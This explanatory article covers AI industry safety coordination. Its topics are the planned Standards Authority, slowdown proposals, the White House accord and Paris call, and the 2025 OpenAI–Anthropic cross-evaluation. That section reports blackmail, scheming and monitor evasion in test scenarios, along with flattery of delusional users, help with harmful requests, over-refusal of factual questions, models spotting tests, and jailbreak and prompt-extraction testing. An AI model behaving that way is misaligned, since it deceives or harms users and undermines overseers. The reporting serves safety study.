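In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed that the United States create an organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before their public release, according to The Straits Times. Testing on that scale needs a lot of computing power, and the organisation would have to compete with the laboratories for staff. He modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

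FINRA is a private organisation, but American law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join it. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them, and an expelled broker can hardly stay in business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves the rules and hears appeals.

An OpenAI spokesperson said on 15 September that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been discussing the idea since Hassabis published it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. The talks therefore began before Amodei's essay of 12 September, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reported. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wrote that month that the company would build a voluntary scheme "with or without government support",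 and that industry standards would complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them.

By late September, the companies were planning to go ahead without the government. They had provisionally named the group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to people familiar with the plan cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

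More detail comes from a Chinese summary of the same reporting by 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It connects the stalled order to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. On this account, the Authority would have four main functions:

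- supporting outside testing of models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how each laboratory should carry out the voluntary commitments it has already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

The third of these could matter most for the frameworks. A promise to test for dangerous capabilities means little until someone specifies which tests to run, how often to run them and what counts as failing. The Authority could also set a shared definition for phrases such as "comparable safeguards", although there is no report that the working group has discussed the clauses that depend on what rivals do.

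The group had not agreed whether the Authority should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up with frontier models and wanted to add tests of their own. The industry could pay for more computing power and higher salaries. But a government centre does not depend on fees from the companies whose models it tests, and it can more easily use classified knowledge about weapons. The group also had not decided how the two would divide the work. If both tested the same model and disagreed, a developer could publicise the more favourable result, so they would at least need a rule about whose finding prevails.

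The definition of a frontier developer was also unsettled. 李 reports that the working group did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or most open-source developers, though the Authority's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough, as judged by benchmarks the Authority would set. The Frontier Model Forum, which includes Meta, already uses a broader definition. A narrow definition spares smaller companies the cost of evaluation, but it may also leave them without a say when the three founders write the rules. Some people in the industry worry about this, and Cohere's chief executive has accused the big American laboratories of forming a cartel, an accusation that is a matter for competition law.

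The likeness to FINRA is limited. Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the Authority would have, and a private body without a law behind it cannot make a developer join. It can expel a member, but the developer can keep selling its models, whereas an expelled broker cannot keep selling shares. The threat of expulsion might still influence developers if large customers, insurers or governments refused to use models from outside the scheme.

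The working group also discussed candidates to lead the Authority, including former US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, and researchers who could serve as scientific advisers, such as METR's founder, Beth Barnes. It had not formally approached some of these people. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the plan, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies simply to answer public worry.

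One news aggregator has since reported a formal launch, but neither the companies nor any news organisation with its own sources seems to have confirmed it, so the Authority is best regarded as still a plan in December 2026. The White House accord, signed five days after the plan became public, is a competitor of sorts. Under it, the six signatory companies are to meet regularly and establish their own standards. They include Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed the public version of the Authority.

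### Slowing down alone or together

Common standards affect how carefully a company builds its next model. Joint restraint affects when it builds one, and the cost of waiting is harder to recover. Employees had raised the subject in a letter in July 2026, although staff cannot commit the companies they work for. Two months later Amodei, who can commit one of them, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*:

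1. Developers admit independent evaluators, who work inside the company with access much like an employee's.
2. The leading companies coordinate the pace at which they improve their models.
3. Governments extend the arrangement through global cooperation.

The steps build on each other. The first makes a coordinated pace easier to check, because evaluators inside each company could catch a secret training run. A company can also take this step alone without falling far behind, and Anthropic committed to it at once. The second step requires rivals to act together. The third addresses developers in other countries, especially China, who could catch up while the American companies held back.

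The essay also completes the argument behind Anthropic's policy change in February. If one developer achieves little by stopping alone, developers who want to slow down have to find a way to do it together. Critics can fairly reply that Anthropic gave up its pledge before anything replaced it.

The other chief executives varied widely in how much they committed to. Altman said that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Hassabis called the direction correct but said that the details needed working through, according to Hindustan Times. Musk posted his agreement. Neither made a new commitment in those replies. Huang opposed the whole approach. Two days after the essay, he told a conference that such warnings were "irresponsible" and that predictions of human extinction had no basis in science. He has a commercial reason to object, because Nvidia would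 sell fewer chips in a long slowdown. The leading laboratories would also have a commercial reason to welcome a slowdown if it held back the companies behind them.

At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Altman promised a slower pace at OpenAI and asked for common standards within and between countries, as Stan reports. OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic later put off the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Each company decided for itself, rather than by agreement with the other, what to pause, when and for how long. OpenAI's summer pause followed a security failure of its own, and a company might well stop to repair such a failure even if it had no competitors.

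Parallel pauses of this kind do little to slow the frontier. If Anthropic waits six weeks while OpenAI trains, the best available model improves about as fast as before and Anthropic falls six weeks behind. OpenAI could pause later in return, but by then it would risk losing its lead. A third developer that never waits would benefit from both pauses.

An agreed pause would need several terms that a developer pausing alone would not have to state. The parties would have to decide whether it covered training, release or use inside the company, since a developer can gain much from a model it never sells. They would also have to agree on a starting date, a way of checking each other, and what ends the pause. A fixed end date is easy to observe, but it may arrive before the safety work is done. Ending the pause when certain safeguards are in place makes more sense technically, but then someone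 has to judge whether they are, and the company that finishes first will want to resume first. The public replies to Amodei settled none of these terms, and formal models of pacing suggest that such details can determine whether a slowdown lowers the risk at all.

### The White House accord and the Paris call

Within two months of Amodei's essay, frontier developers had signed two joint documents on safety, neither of which includes an agreement to slow down. The first was the White House accord of 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The second was the Paris call for AI safety and security, which came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November.

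| | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. | At first six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups. Developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. |
| **Main duties** | Internal controls on dangerous capabilities and on models that break into systems; an internal team to check the controls; an outside auditor; a board committee to oversee all this. | Disclose capabilities and known risks; be able to shut models down, including during training; support independent evaluation where appropriate; work on common standards and early warnings. |
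| **Verification** | Each company hires its own auditor or evaluator. There is no common testing method. | Independent evaluation in principle, under national authorities. No particular body has the job. |
| **Sanction** | None. | None. |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not join the call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The accord therefore covers more of the leading American laboratories, while the call includes Microsoft and several European companies and is supported by governments from four continents.

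The list of signatories to the Paris call has changed since the first day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and describes the call as open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also name verification, the document's weak point, among the areas that urgently need results. The Canadian version names only transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

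The accord has the more practical design. Its first layer of controls covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, both during training and after release. It also calls for each company to keep its models from hacking, or from entering computer systems in ways the company did not intend, a clause that follows containment failures earlier in the year. The other three layers check the first, much as a bank's internal auditors, outside auditors and board check its accounts. However, the outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. As a result, two companies could pass audits of very different rigour.

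The accord had no timetable at first. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, its chairs and the companies agreed on dates for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as four central goals. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. CNA quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have their independent board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

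Some of these steps will be easier to check than others. Announcements are public, so by January anyone will be able to see which companies have described their process. But a company can hire an auditor or hold a board meeting without telling the public, and a minimum standard that it writes for itself may be very low. The meetings on common standards could help, but the 3 December timetable includes no date for agreeing on those standards.

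The Paris call covers more than the accord, but in weaker language. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might include testing methods and the results of stress tests. This would let outsiders compare different companies' models, which the accord does not provide for. Developers also commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model within their control, even one in training or in use only inside the company. They acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", in which someone edits an open-weight model to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, but accept no specific duty to prevent it.

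Elsewhere, qualifications weaken the commitments considerably. Developers are to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already invites some outside testers can truthfully claim to comply without changing anything. On incidents, signatories commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning. But for warnings between AI companies, they only "recognize the value" of strengthening the arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help, which makes the early-warning pledge less firm than its heading suggests. As Stanciuc notes, there are also no shared limits on risk, so no level of danger would oblige every signatory to stop.

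### Whether voluntary pledges have force

Critics immediately attacked the Paris call on these grounds. The French safety group CeSIA said that it lacked a means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he didn't object to anything in the statement, but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up. As evidence, he cited the February 2026 attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, by a gunman whose account OpenAI had banned months earlier without telling the police. In September, Bill Gates said more broadly that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

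Anthropic's history is probably the best evidence for the critics. At Seoul the company promised not to develop a model if it could not bring the risk below its threshold. Less than two years later, it made its pledge to pause depend on how far ahead of its competitors it was. The two positions are hard to reconcile, but no one had the job of deciding whether Anthropic had broken its promise, and it carried on after some bad publicity. Anthropic is often thought the most cautious of the large developers, so it would be surprising if the others kept a promise that hurt their business for longer than Anthropic did.

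In a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Zuckerberg defended the newly signed White House accord, writing that its controls and multiple layers of audits should give people more confidence in the technology. This assumes that the companies will keep their promises, which is the point in dispute. Lehane argues more convincingly that legislation is slow, models improve quickly, and a voluntary scheme can start now and work alongside a later law. The accord's timetable gives his argument some support, since signatories are due to have auditors three months after signing, and few legislatures could act that quickly.

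Legislators can also turn voluntary pledges into law. According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". California did something similar with safety frameworks, which most of the largest frontier developers were already using. A 2025 state law requires these developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to follow it. This approach has limits, because a company that writes its own framework can include a clause that lets it relax its safeguards when a rival has fewer. Relaxing them would then comply with the framework.

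Even without a special law, a public promise carries some legal risk. American consumer law forbids deceptive statements to customers, so a regulator could in principle sue a developer that advertised an independent audit and never held one. A promise to hire an auditor by a given date is definite enough for such a case, while a promise to "aim to" hold a meeting carries much less risk.

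## Testing each other's models

Under the White House accord, each developer hires its own auditor and could choose a lenient one, whereas a competitor has less reason to be lenient. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August.

The exercise falls between information sharing and joint research. Each company let a rival test its model directly, rather than deciding what to reveal about it. But each company chose, ran and scored its tests separately.

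### How the exercise worked

Anthropic tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer at once, and o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that work through a problem in text before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which can do either. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. The results were already partly out of date when the papers came out, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5. Newer models have since superseded all six, so the exercise is now more useful as an example of method than as evidence about current models.

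Each company tested the other's models through the public API, the interface that paying developers use to connect their software to a model. Each relaxed some of the separate filters that screen requests to its models and their answers, because these would have blocked many of the tests. The models kept their trained tendency to refuse. The findings therefore describe the models themselves and don't show what an ordinary user of ChatGPT or the Claude app could have obtained.

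*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to evade oversight. OpenAI (2025) tested how the Claude models handled conflicting instructions, jailbreaks and factual questions, and whether they schemed, meaning that they deceived people or deliberately underperformed to reach a goal. Both companies wanted to know what a model might attempt under pressure, and neither tried to estimate how often models would do so in real use.

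The companies exchanged results before publishing, to reduce the risk of major misunderstandings. They published in parallel, so neither had to face public scrutiny first. But each held unflattering results about the other, which gave both a reason to be polite. Anthropic's blunt criticism of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 suggests that this had little effect, though outsiders cannot compare the published papers with what the companies first showed each other.

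### Results

A business that builds on a model gives it standing instructions, which should override what a user asks for later. OpenAI tested this by hiding a password in the instructions and trying to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. In longer conversations, where the user pressed the model to break its instructions, the Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3. The Claude models probably had an advantage, because OpenAI's testers had developed these conversations using particular OpenAI models and then replayed them to Claude.

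Some of the failures were good responses. In one test, the models were told to speak only in poems, and the user then described an emergency that looked like a severe allergic reaction. Every model stopped writing in verse and gave direct advice, which counted as failing to follow the instruction.

Anthropic studied misuse with an automated auditor, a version of Claude that played the user and invented the situation. Another Claude model scored the conversations, usually with the tested model's identity hidden. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests, including some about drugs, weapons and terrorist attacks, when their standing instructions encouraged it. Opus 4 did some of this too but resisted more, while o3 and Sonnet 4 were the most cautious. The auditor also tested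 less extreme misuse. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 steered a 68-year-old widow's savings into risky investments that would have roughly tripled her adviser's fees.

OpenAI asked the models 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, for about 1,200 attempts in all. The reasoning models from both companies generally resisted, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader.

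The companies built these tests separately and still broadly agree that o3 was much harder to misuse than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, which makes the finding more credible than either set of scores alone. But when Anthropic ran a second auditor that chose its own lines of attack, o3 did no better than the Claude models.

Anthropic and OpenAI found that different models refused more, but both results can be right because the companies tested different kinds of caution. Anthropic's extreme scenarios tested caution about harm. In them, o3 refused harmless or defensible requests most often, in about 4 per cent of conversations, while Sonnet 4 did so in less than 1 per cent. OpenAI's tests of factual knowledge measured caution about being wrong, and there the Claude models refused more often than OpenAI's, as much as 70 per cent of the time.

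OpenAI ran the factual tests without web search, which makes them much harder. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made more errors. On a second set of short questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models. If half of all answers are right, a model that answers all 100 questions gets 50 right and 50 wrong, while a model that answers only 30 gets 15 right and 15 wrong. The model that answers fewer questions is preferable if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, and otherwise the other model is. The test results don't show which company made the better choice, because that depends on what people use the answers for.

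OpenAI's paper has no test of flattery. Anthropic found that every model except o3 struggled with flattery to some degree. The most worrying cases involved simulated users who seemed delusional, and they were most common with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. A model would typically push back at first and suggest that the user seek help, then become encouraging after the user ignored the suggestion for a few turns. Even o3 once went along with a cancer patient's increasingly implausible story of being poisoned by an oncologist. A test that scores only one reply would miss this pattern. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real conversations, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

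Both companies also placed the models in invented situations where misbehaviour would benefit them. In Anthropic's best-known scenario, where a model has the chance to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9 per cent of samples and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two, so the figures are not comparable with those for other models. Bowman and colleagues regard such results as proof that a model is capable of the behaviour, not as a measure of how misaligned it is. In another test, a model had to complete a harmful side task undetected by a monitoring system. The Claude models succeeded more often, mostly because they were better at using the tools in Anthropic's set-up.

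OpenAI tested both companies' models in 13 simulated settings it had designed with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In one, a model could gain access to a restricted tool only by promising not to use it. OpenAI ran each setting 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on schemed more. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* later summarised the 2025 exercise as showing that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers, a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

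An average over 13 settings can hide important differences between models. A model that schemed in every run of one setting and never in the other twelve would average 7.7 per cent, the same as a model that schemed in 7.7 per cent of runs in every setting. The first has one serious flaw that its developer could perhaps fix, while the second is slightly unreliable throughout. OpenAI therefore also counted the settings in which each model never schemed. Even finding no scheming in a setting is weak evidence about rare behaviour, since something that happens in 1 per cent of runs has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

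### What the companies learned

The exercise mostly confirmed what OpenAI already believed. Its own tests had shown that reasoning models were more robust, and it was already working on the misuse and flattery that Anthropic reported. The new information came from scenarios OpenAI didn't usually test, such as whistleblowing and the quasi-spiritual talk that some models drift into in very long conversations. All the models occasionally reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to, and Opus 4 did so slightly more often than the rest.

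Anthropic says that it learned about limitations in its models from OpenAI's results, which also gave it new evidence on robustness and instruction following. It doesn't link this to specific fixes. One limitation it may have learned about is its models' refusals to answer factual questions, because its own refusal test had found little sign of overcaution.

Both companies also learned about their own tests. OpenAI's automatic grader recognised blunt refusals but often misjudged a model that declined tactfully or steered the user towards something harmless. It made these mistakes with every model, but more often with the Claude models. A company that tests only its own models can easily build a grader that suits the way those models respond, and never notice. Exposing such flaws is probably the best argument for the exercise, since neither company says the other found a serious danger it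 had missed.

### Limits

Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude. The software passed tool requests to OpenAI's models as plain text instead of through OpenAI's own mechanism, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 per cent of all conversations. It also did not keep the reasoning models' working between turns, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini in particular. Anthropic left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with the interface that Anthropic's tools best supported.

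OpenAI had the opposite problem, because it had designed nearly all its scheming scenarios to find weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models. It could not know what equally persistent work on Claude would have uncovered. OpenAI's models also accept an extra layer of instructions from developers, which raised o3's score above 0.98 on a test where the model had to tutor a student without giving away the answer. OpenAI left this feature out of its main results because Claude had no equivalent.

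Neither company saw the other's training data or the inner workings of its models. OpenAI could quote Opus 4's reasoning text, and it noticed that Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with lying even while misleading people. By contrast, o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, which makes o3 easier to monitor. Anthropic could not make the same check because it had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

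All the high-stakes settings were artificial, and OpenAI found cases where Opus 4 and o3 described the scenario as a possible test in their reasoning. A model that behaves well because it identifies a possible test may behave differently in real use, so a low rate of scheming in these settings may understate the risk. Artificial settings can also exaggerate the danger, because few real users present a model with such contrived temptations.

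### The commercial access dispute

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude between the tests and their publication. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 1 August. OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude's coding tool before the launch of GPT-5, which Anthropic called a direct violation of its terms. The terms prohibit customers from using Claude to develop competing products (The Decoder, *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*).

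Reports that Anthropic still allowed OpenAI to use its models for safety work appear to be right. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes WIRED's report that an Anthropic spokesman promised OpenAI would still have API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry, and that the decision to revoke its access was disappointing because its own API remained open to Anthropic. The revocation probably didn't affect the joint exercise, since Anthropic dates the exercise to June and early July.

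The dispute shows how hard it is to separate access for safety testing from access for product research. OpenAI had reportedly compared Claude with its own models on coding and writing, as well as on prompts about self-harm and defamation, and had used the results to adjust its models. Such a comparison serves both purposes, so a developer that wants to allow only safety testing has to trust its rival's stated reason for wanting access.

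### No public successor

OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba used the publication to argue that laboratories should test rivals' models more widely (Zeff, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, TechCrunch, 2025). By December 2026, there was no public sign of a second exchange between the two companies, or of one that included another developer. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal, 2026), but nobody has announced that the three will test each other's models.

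OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to a successor in 2026, when they discussed a contract to test each other's models, but they seem to have dropped it. The title of the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, suggests that they had not reached an agreement, and 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* places the discussions earlier in the year. This fits Ehsan's account of an abandoned deal better than the reports of ongoing negotiations.

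The contract would have made testing legally binding, but it covered only models already on sale, so neither company could have warned the other before a release. Depending on its wording, the promise not to keep the other company's data could also have stopped testers from saving the conversations that both 2025 papers used as evidence.

Nobody has publicly explained why the deal failed. Ehsan suggests two obstacles, liability and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Distillation is a weak explanation, because a company could already query the released models as a customer, though training on the answers would breach the terms. On liability, Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme, said that a laboratory would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. This would make warnings hard to ignore, but it also gives a company's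 lawyers a reason to avoid receiving any. Ehsan adds that the first company to accept such tests would have a written record of known risks that its competitors would not. But internal tests also create written records, and both companies have since opened up to outside evaluators, who will create more.

The effort involved may be a simpler explanation. Bowman and colleagues predicted in 2025 that closely coordinated exercises would remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests would reach more developers with less effort, and Anthropic was already releasing several of its tools for this purpose. But once a test is public, developers can train their models to pass it.

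A developer can also test a rival's public model without any agreement, as Amazon's researchers reportedly did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. The findings reached the US government and led to export controls. In the 2025 exercise, by contrast, each company could see the other's findings and correct misunderstandings before anyone else read them.

### Rivals and outside evaluators as testers

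While cross-testing stalled, both companies gave outside evaluators much deeper access than they had given each other. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

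Anthropic is giving six METR employees access similar to its own risk team's, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. It is also talking to other evaluators, including Accenture and SecureBio, and plans to sort them into three tiers by how much they can see and whether they need permission to publish.

| | A rival, on the terms of 2025 | Outside evaluators, on the terms of 2026 |
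|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Only those already released. | Some unreleased models too, and at OpenAI also models in training. |
| **Inside view** | None beyond the API, and only some filters relaxed. | At OpenAI, where a project needs them: source code, training data, saved versions of a model, monitoring systems and talks with staff (ITPro). At Anthropic: almost everything except user data, legal material and model architecture (Punto Informatico). |
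| **Tests** | In-house tests that may be unpublished, with the rival's own models for comparison. | The evaluator's own tests. It can also check the developer's. |
| **Publication** | Each side publishes after an exchange of results. | METR can publish on Anthropic without its consent, but Anthropic may ask it to black out material in defined categories. |

The evaluators see far more than a rival with API access. Such a rival can discover that a model deceives people, but it can't look up when the behaviour first appeared in training, check whether the developer's monitors caught it, or ask an engineer what happened after an earlier incident. The containment failures of 2026 made these questions pressing, because several of the escapes happened during internal tests, where no outside customer could have seen them.

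A rival has a different advantage because it builds such models itself. Its staff know from experience which training shortcuts lead to which faults, and they can compare a competitor's model with one whose history they know completely. They can also check their own models at once for any fault they find. Few other evaluators can match a frontier developer's computing power or salaries. A rival also does not depend on the developer it is testing for income or reputation.

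NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports doubts about the independence of outside evaluators and about the state of the science. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no shares in the company and take no funding from it, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But the developer still chooses which evaluators get access, and an evaluator that embarrasses one developer may worry that others will turn it away. When a rival developer does the testing, its bias is easier to see. The rival gains customers if the other developer's model looks dangerous, so readers will discount its criticism. It may also be lenient if the other developer is about to publish results on the rival's own models.

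For most purposes, an evaluator with inside access is a better tester than a rival developer, provided it can publish freely. Rivals are most useful for the tests they have built and kept private. METR could combine the two approaches because it has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. If both companies consented, its staff could run OpenAI's private tests on an unreleased Claude model and Anthropic's on an unreleased GPT model. Neither company would need to give the other access to its models, and METR could report a serious fault before the model was released.

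## Doing safety research together

When one developer tests a rival's model, it seldom learns why the model misbehaves, because the cause usually lies in how the rival trained it. Two developers might find causes that neither would find alone if they trained their models differently and compared the results, but developers have hardly ever run such experiments. When rival developers do research together, they nearly always pool something less sensitive than their models.

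### Names, money, tools and models

Joint research carries the least risk for companies when their researchers endorse a shared position or method. The best-documented example is a 2025 paper in which about 40 researchers, many of them at rival developers, asked the industry to keep models' reasoning readable. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a shared method, a scale for grading jailbreaks. The Forum is accepting public comments on the scale until 21 December 2026 and will review them with its members.

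Pooling money requires a little more cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund has more than $10 million and pays independent researchers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. In December 2025 it announced its second round of grants, worth over $5 million. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the money went to 11 projects out of more than 100 proposals, so the average grant was over $450,000.

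The AI Safety Fund's $10 million is useful money for a university group but very little for the companies. It is less than 0.01% of the several hundred billion dollars that the large developers spend on infrastructure. The fund has also become less independent of its donors. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran it until announcing in June 2025 that the institute was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, has managed it directly since then (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*), although one of the fund's purposes is to make independent testing of frontier models possible. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that tackle urgent bottlenecks.

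Some of the money has gone into tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes new tests of models' knowledge of dangerous viruses and bacteria, which researchers built with the fund's support. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and its partners wrote practical questions about laboratory work with viruses for one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions from their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent. Shared tests like this let researchers compare scores across developers, but they can't be completely public because the questions would end up in training data and some of the answers would help an attacker. By contrast, ROOST, a non-profit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox helped to launch in 2025, gives its code away, but its tools mainly help online platforms to find abusive material.

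Companies can also run joint experiments using their staff or unreleased models. A few experiments have brought together staff from several companies. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar tricks. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. At least two of the researchers had been colleagues at Google before joining its competitors, so old friendships may explain the paper better than company policy. The defences had already been published, and nobody had to expose an unreleased model.

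No two rival frontier developers are publicly known to have used their unreleased models in a joint experiment.

### Three papers by rival researchers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had three authors at Google, including Dario Amodei, and one each at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wanted to turn vague worries about AI accidents into problems engineers could work on, and they explained five of them with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer (a negative side effect), or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees any dirt (reward hacking). Its owner can't watch it all day, so it has to learn good behaviour from occasional checks (scalable oversight). While trying out new ways to clean, it shouldn't put a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory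 (distributional shift).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was a joint effort to choose research problems, review earlier work and suggest experiments, none of which the researchers ran themselves. Its list gave competing laboratories a common vocabulary, and in 2017 DeepMind built a set of small test environments around several of the problems. The researchers' employers had committed only some of their time, and the group soon scattered. Dario Amodei moved to OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic with Chris Olah, another co-author. Jacob Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, one of the four evaluators that OpenAI let in last month. 李 reports that Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, is a possible scientific adviser to the planned Standards Authority.

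*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) reports a real joint experiment. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train a system to do things that are easy to recognise but hard to define, such as a backflip. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The system tries things out in a simulation, and the program cuts its attempts into clips a second or two long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
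3. A second program, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour that people pick.
4. The system practises to earn higher predicted scores, which produces new clips to compare.

The reward predictor turns scores into a forecast of the person's choice. If *R*(A) is its total score for clip A, and *R*(B) its total for clip B, then

probability that the person picks A = e^*R*(A) / (e^*R*(A) + e^*R*(B))

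Suppose clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1. The formula then gives A a 73 per cent chance of being picked. If the person picks B, the program adjusts its scores to raise B's predicted chance. With 700 comparisons, several simulated robots learned their tasks nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. A one-legged robot learned backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

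Both companies assigned staff to the project and announced it publicly, so it was more than a private arrangement between researchers, although no contract became public. The two teams published a follow-up paper in 2018, after which the partnership seems to have ended. OpenAI later used a version of the method to make GPT-3 follow instructions and then to train ChatGPT, and its competitors adopted it for their own assistants.

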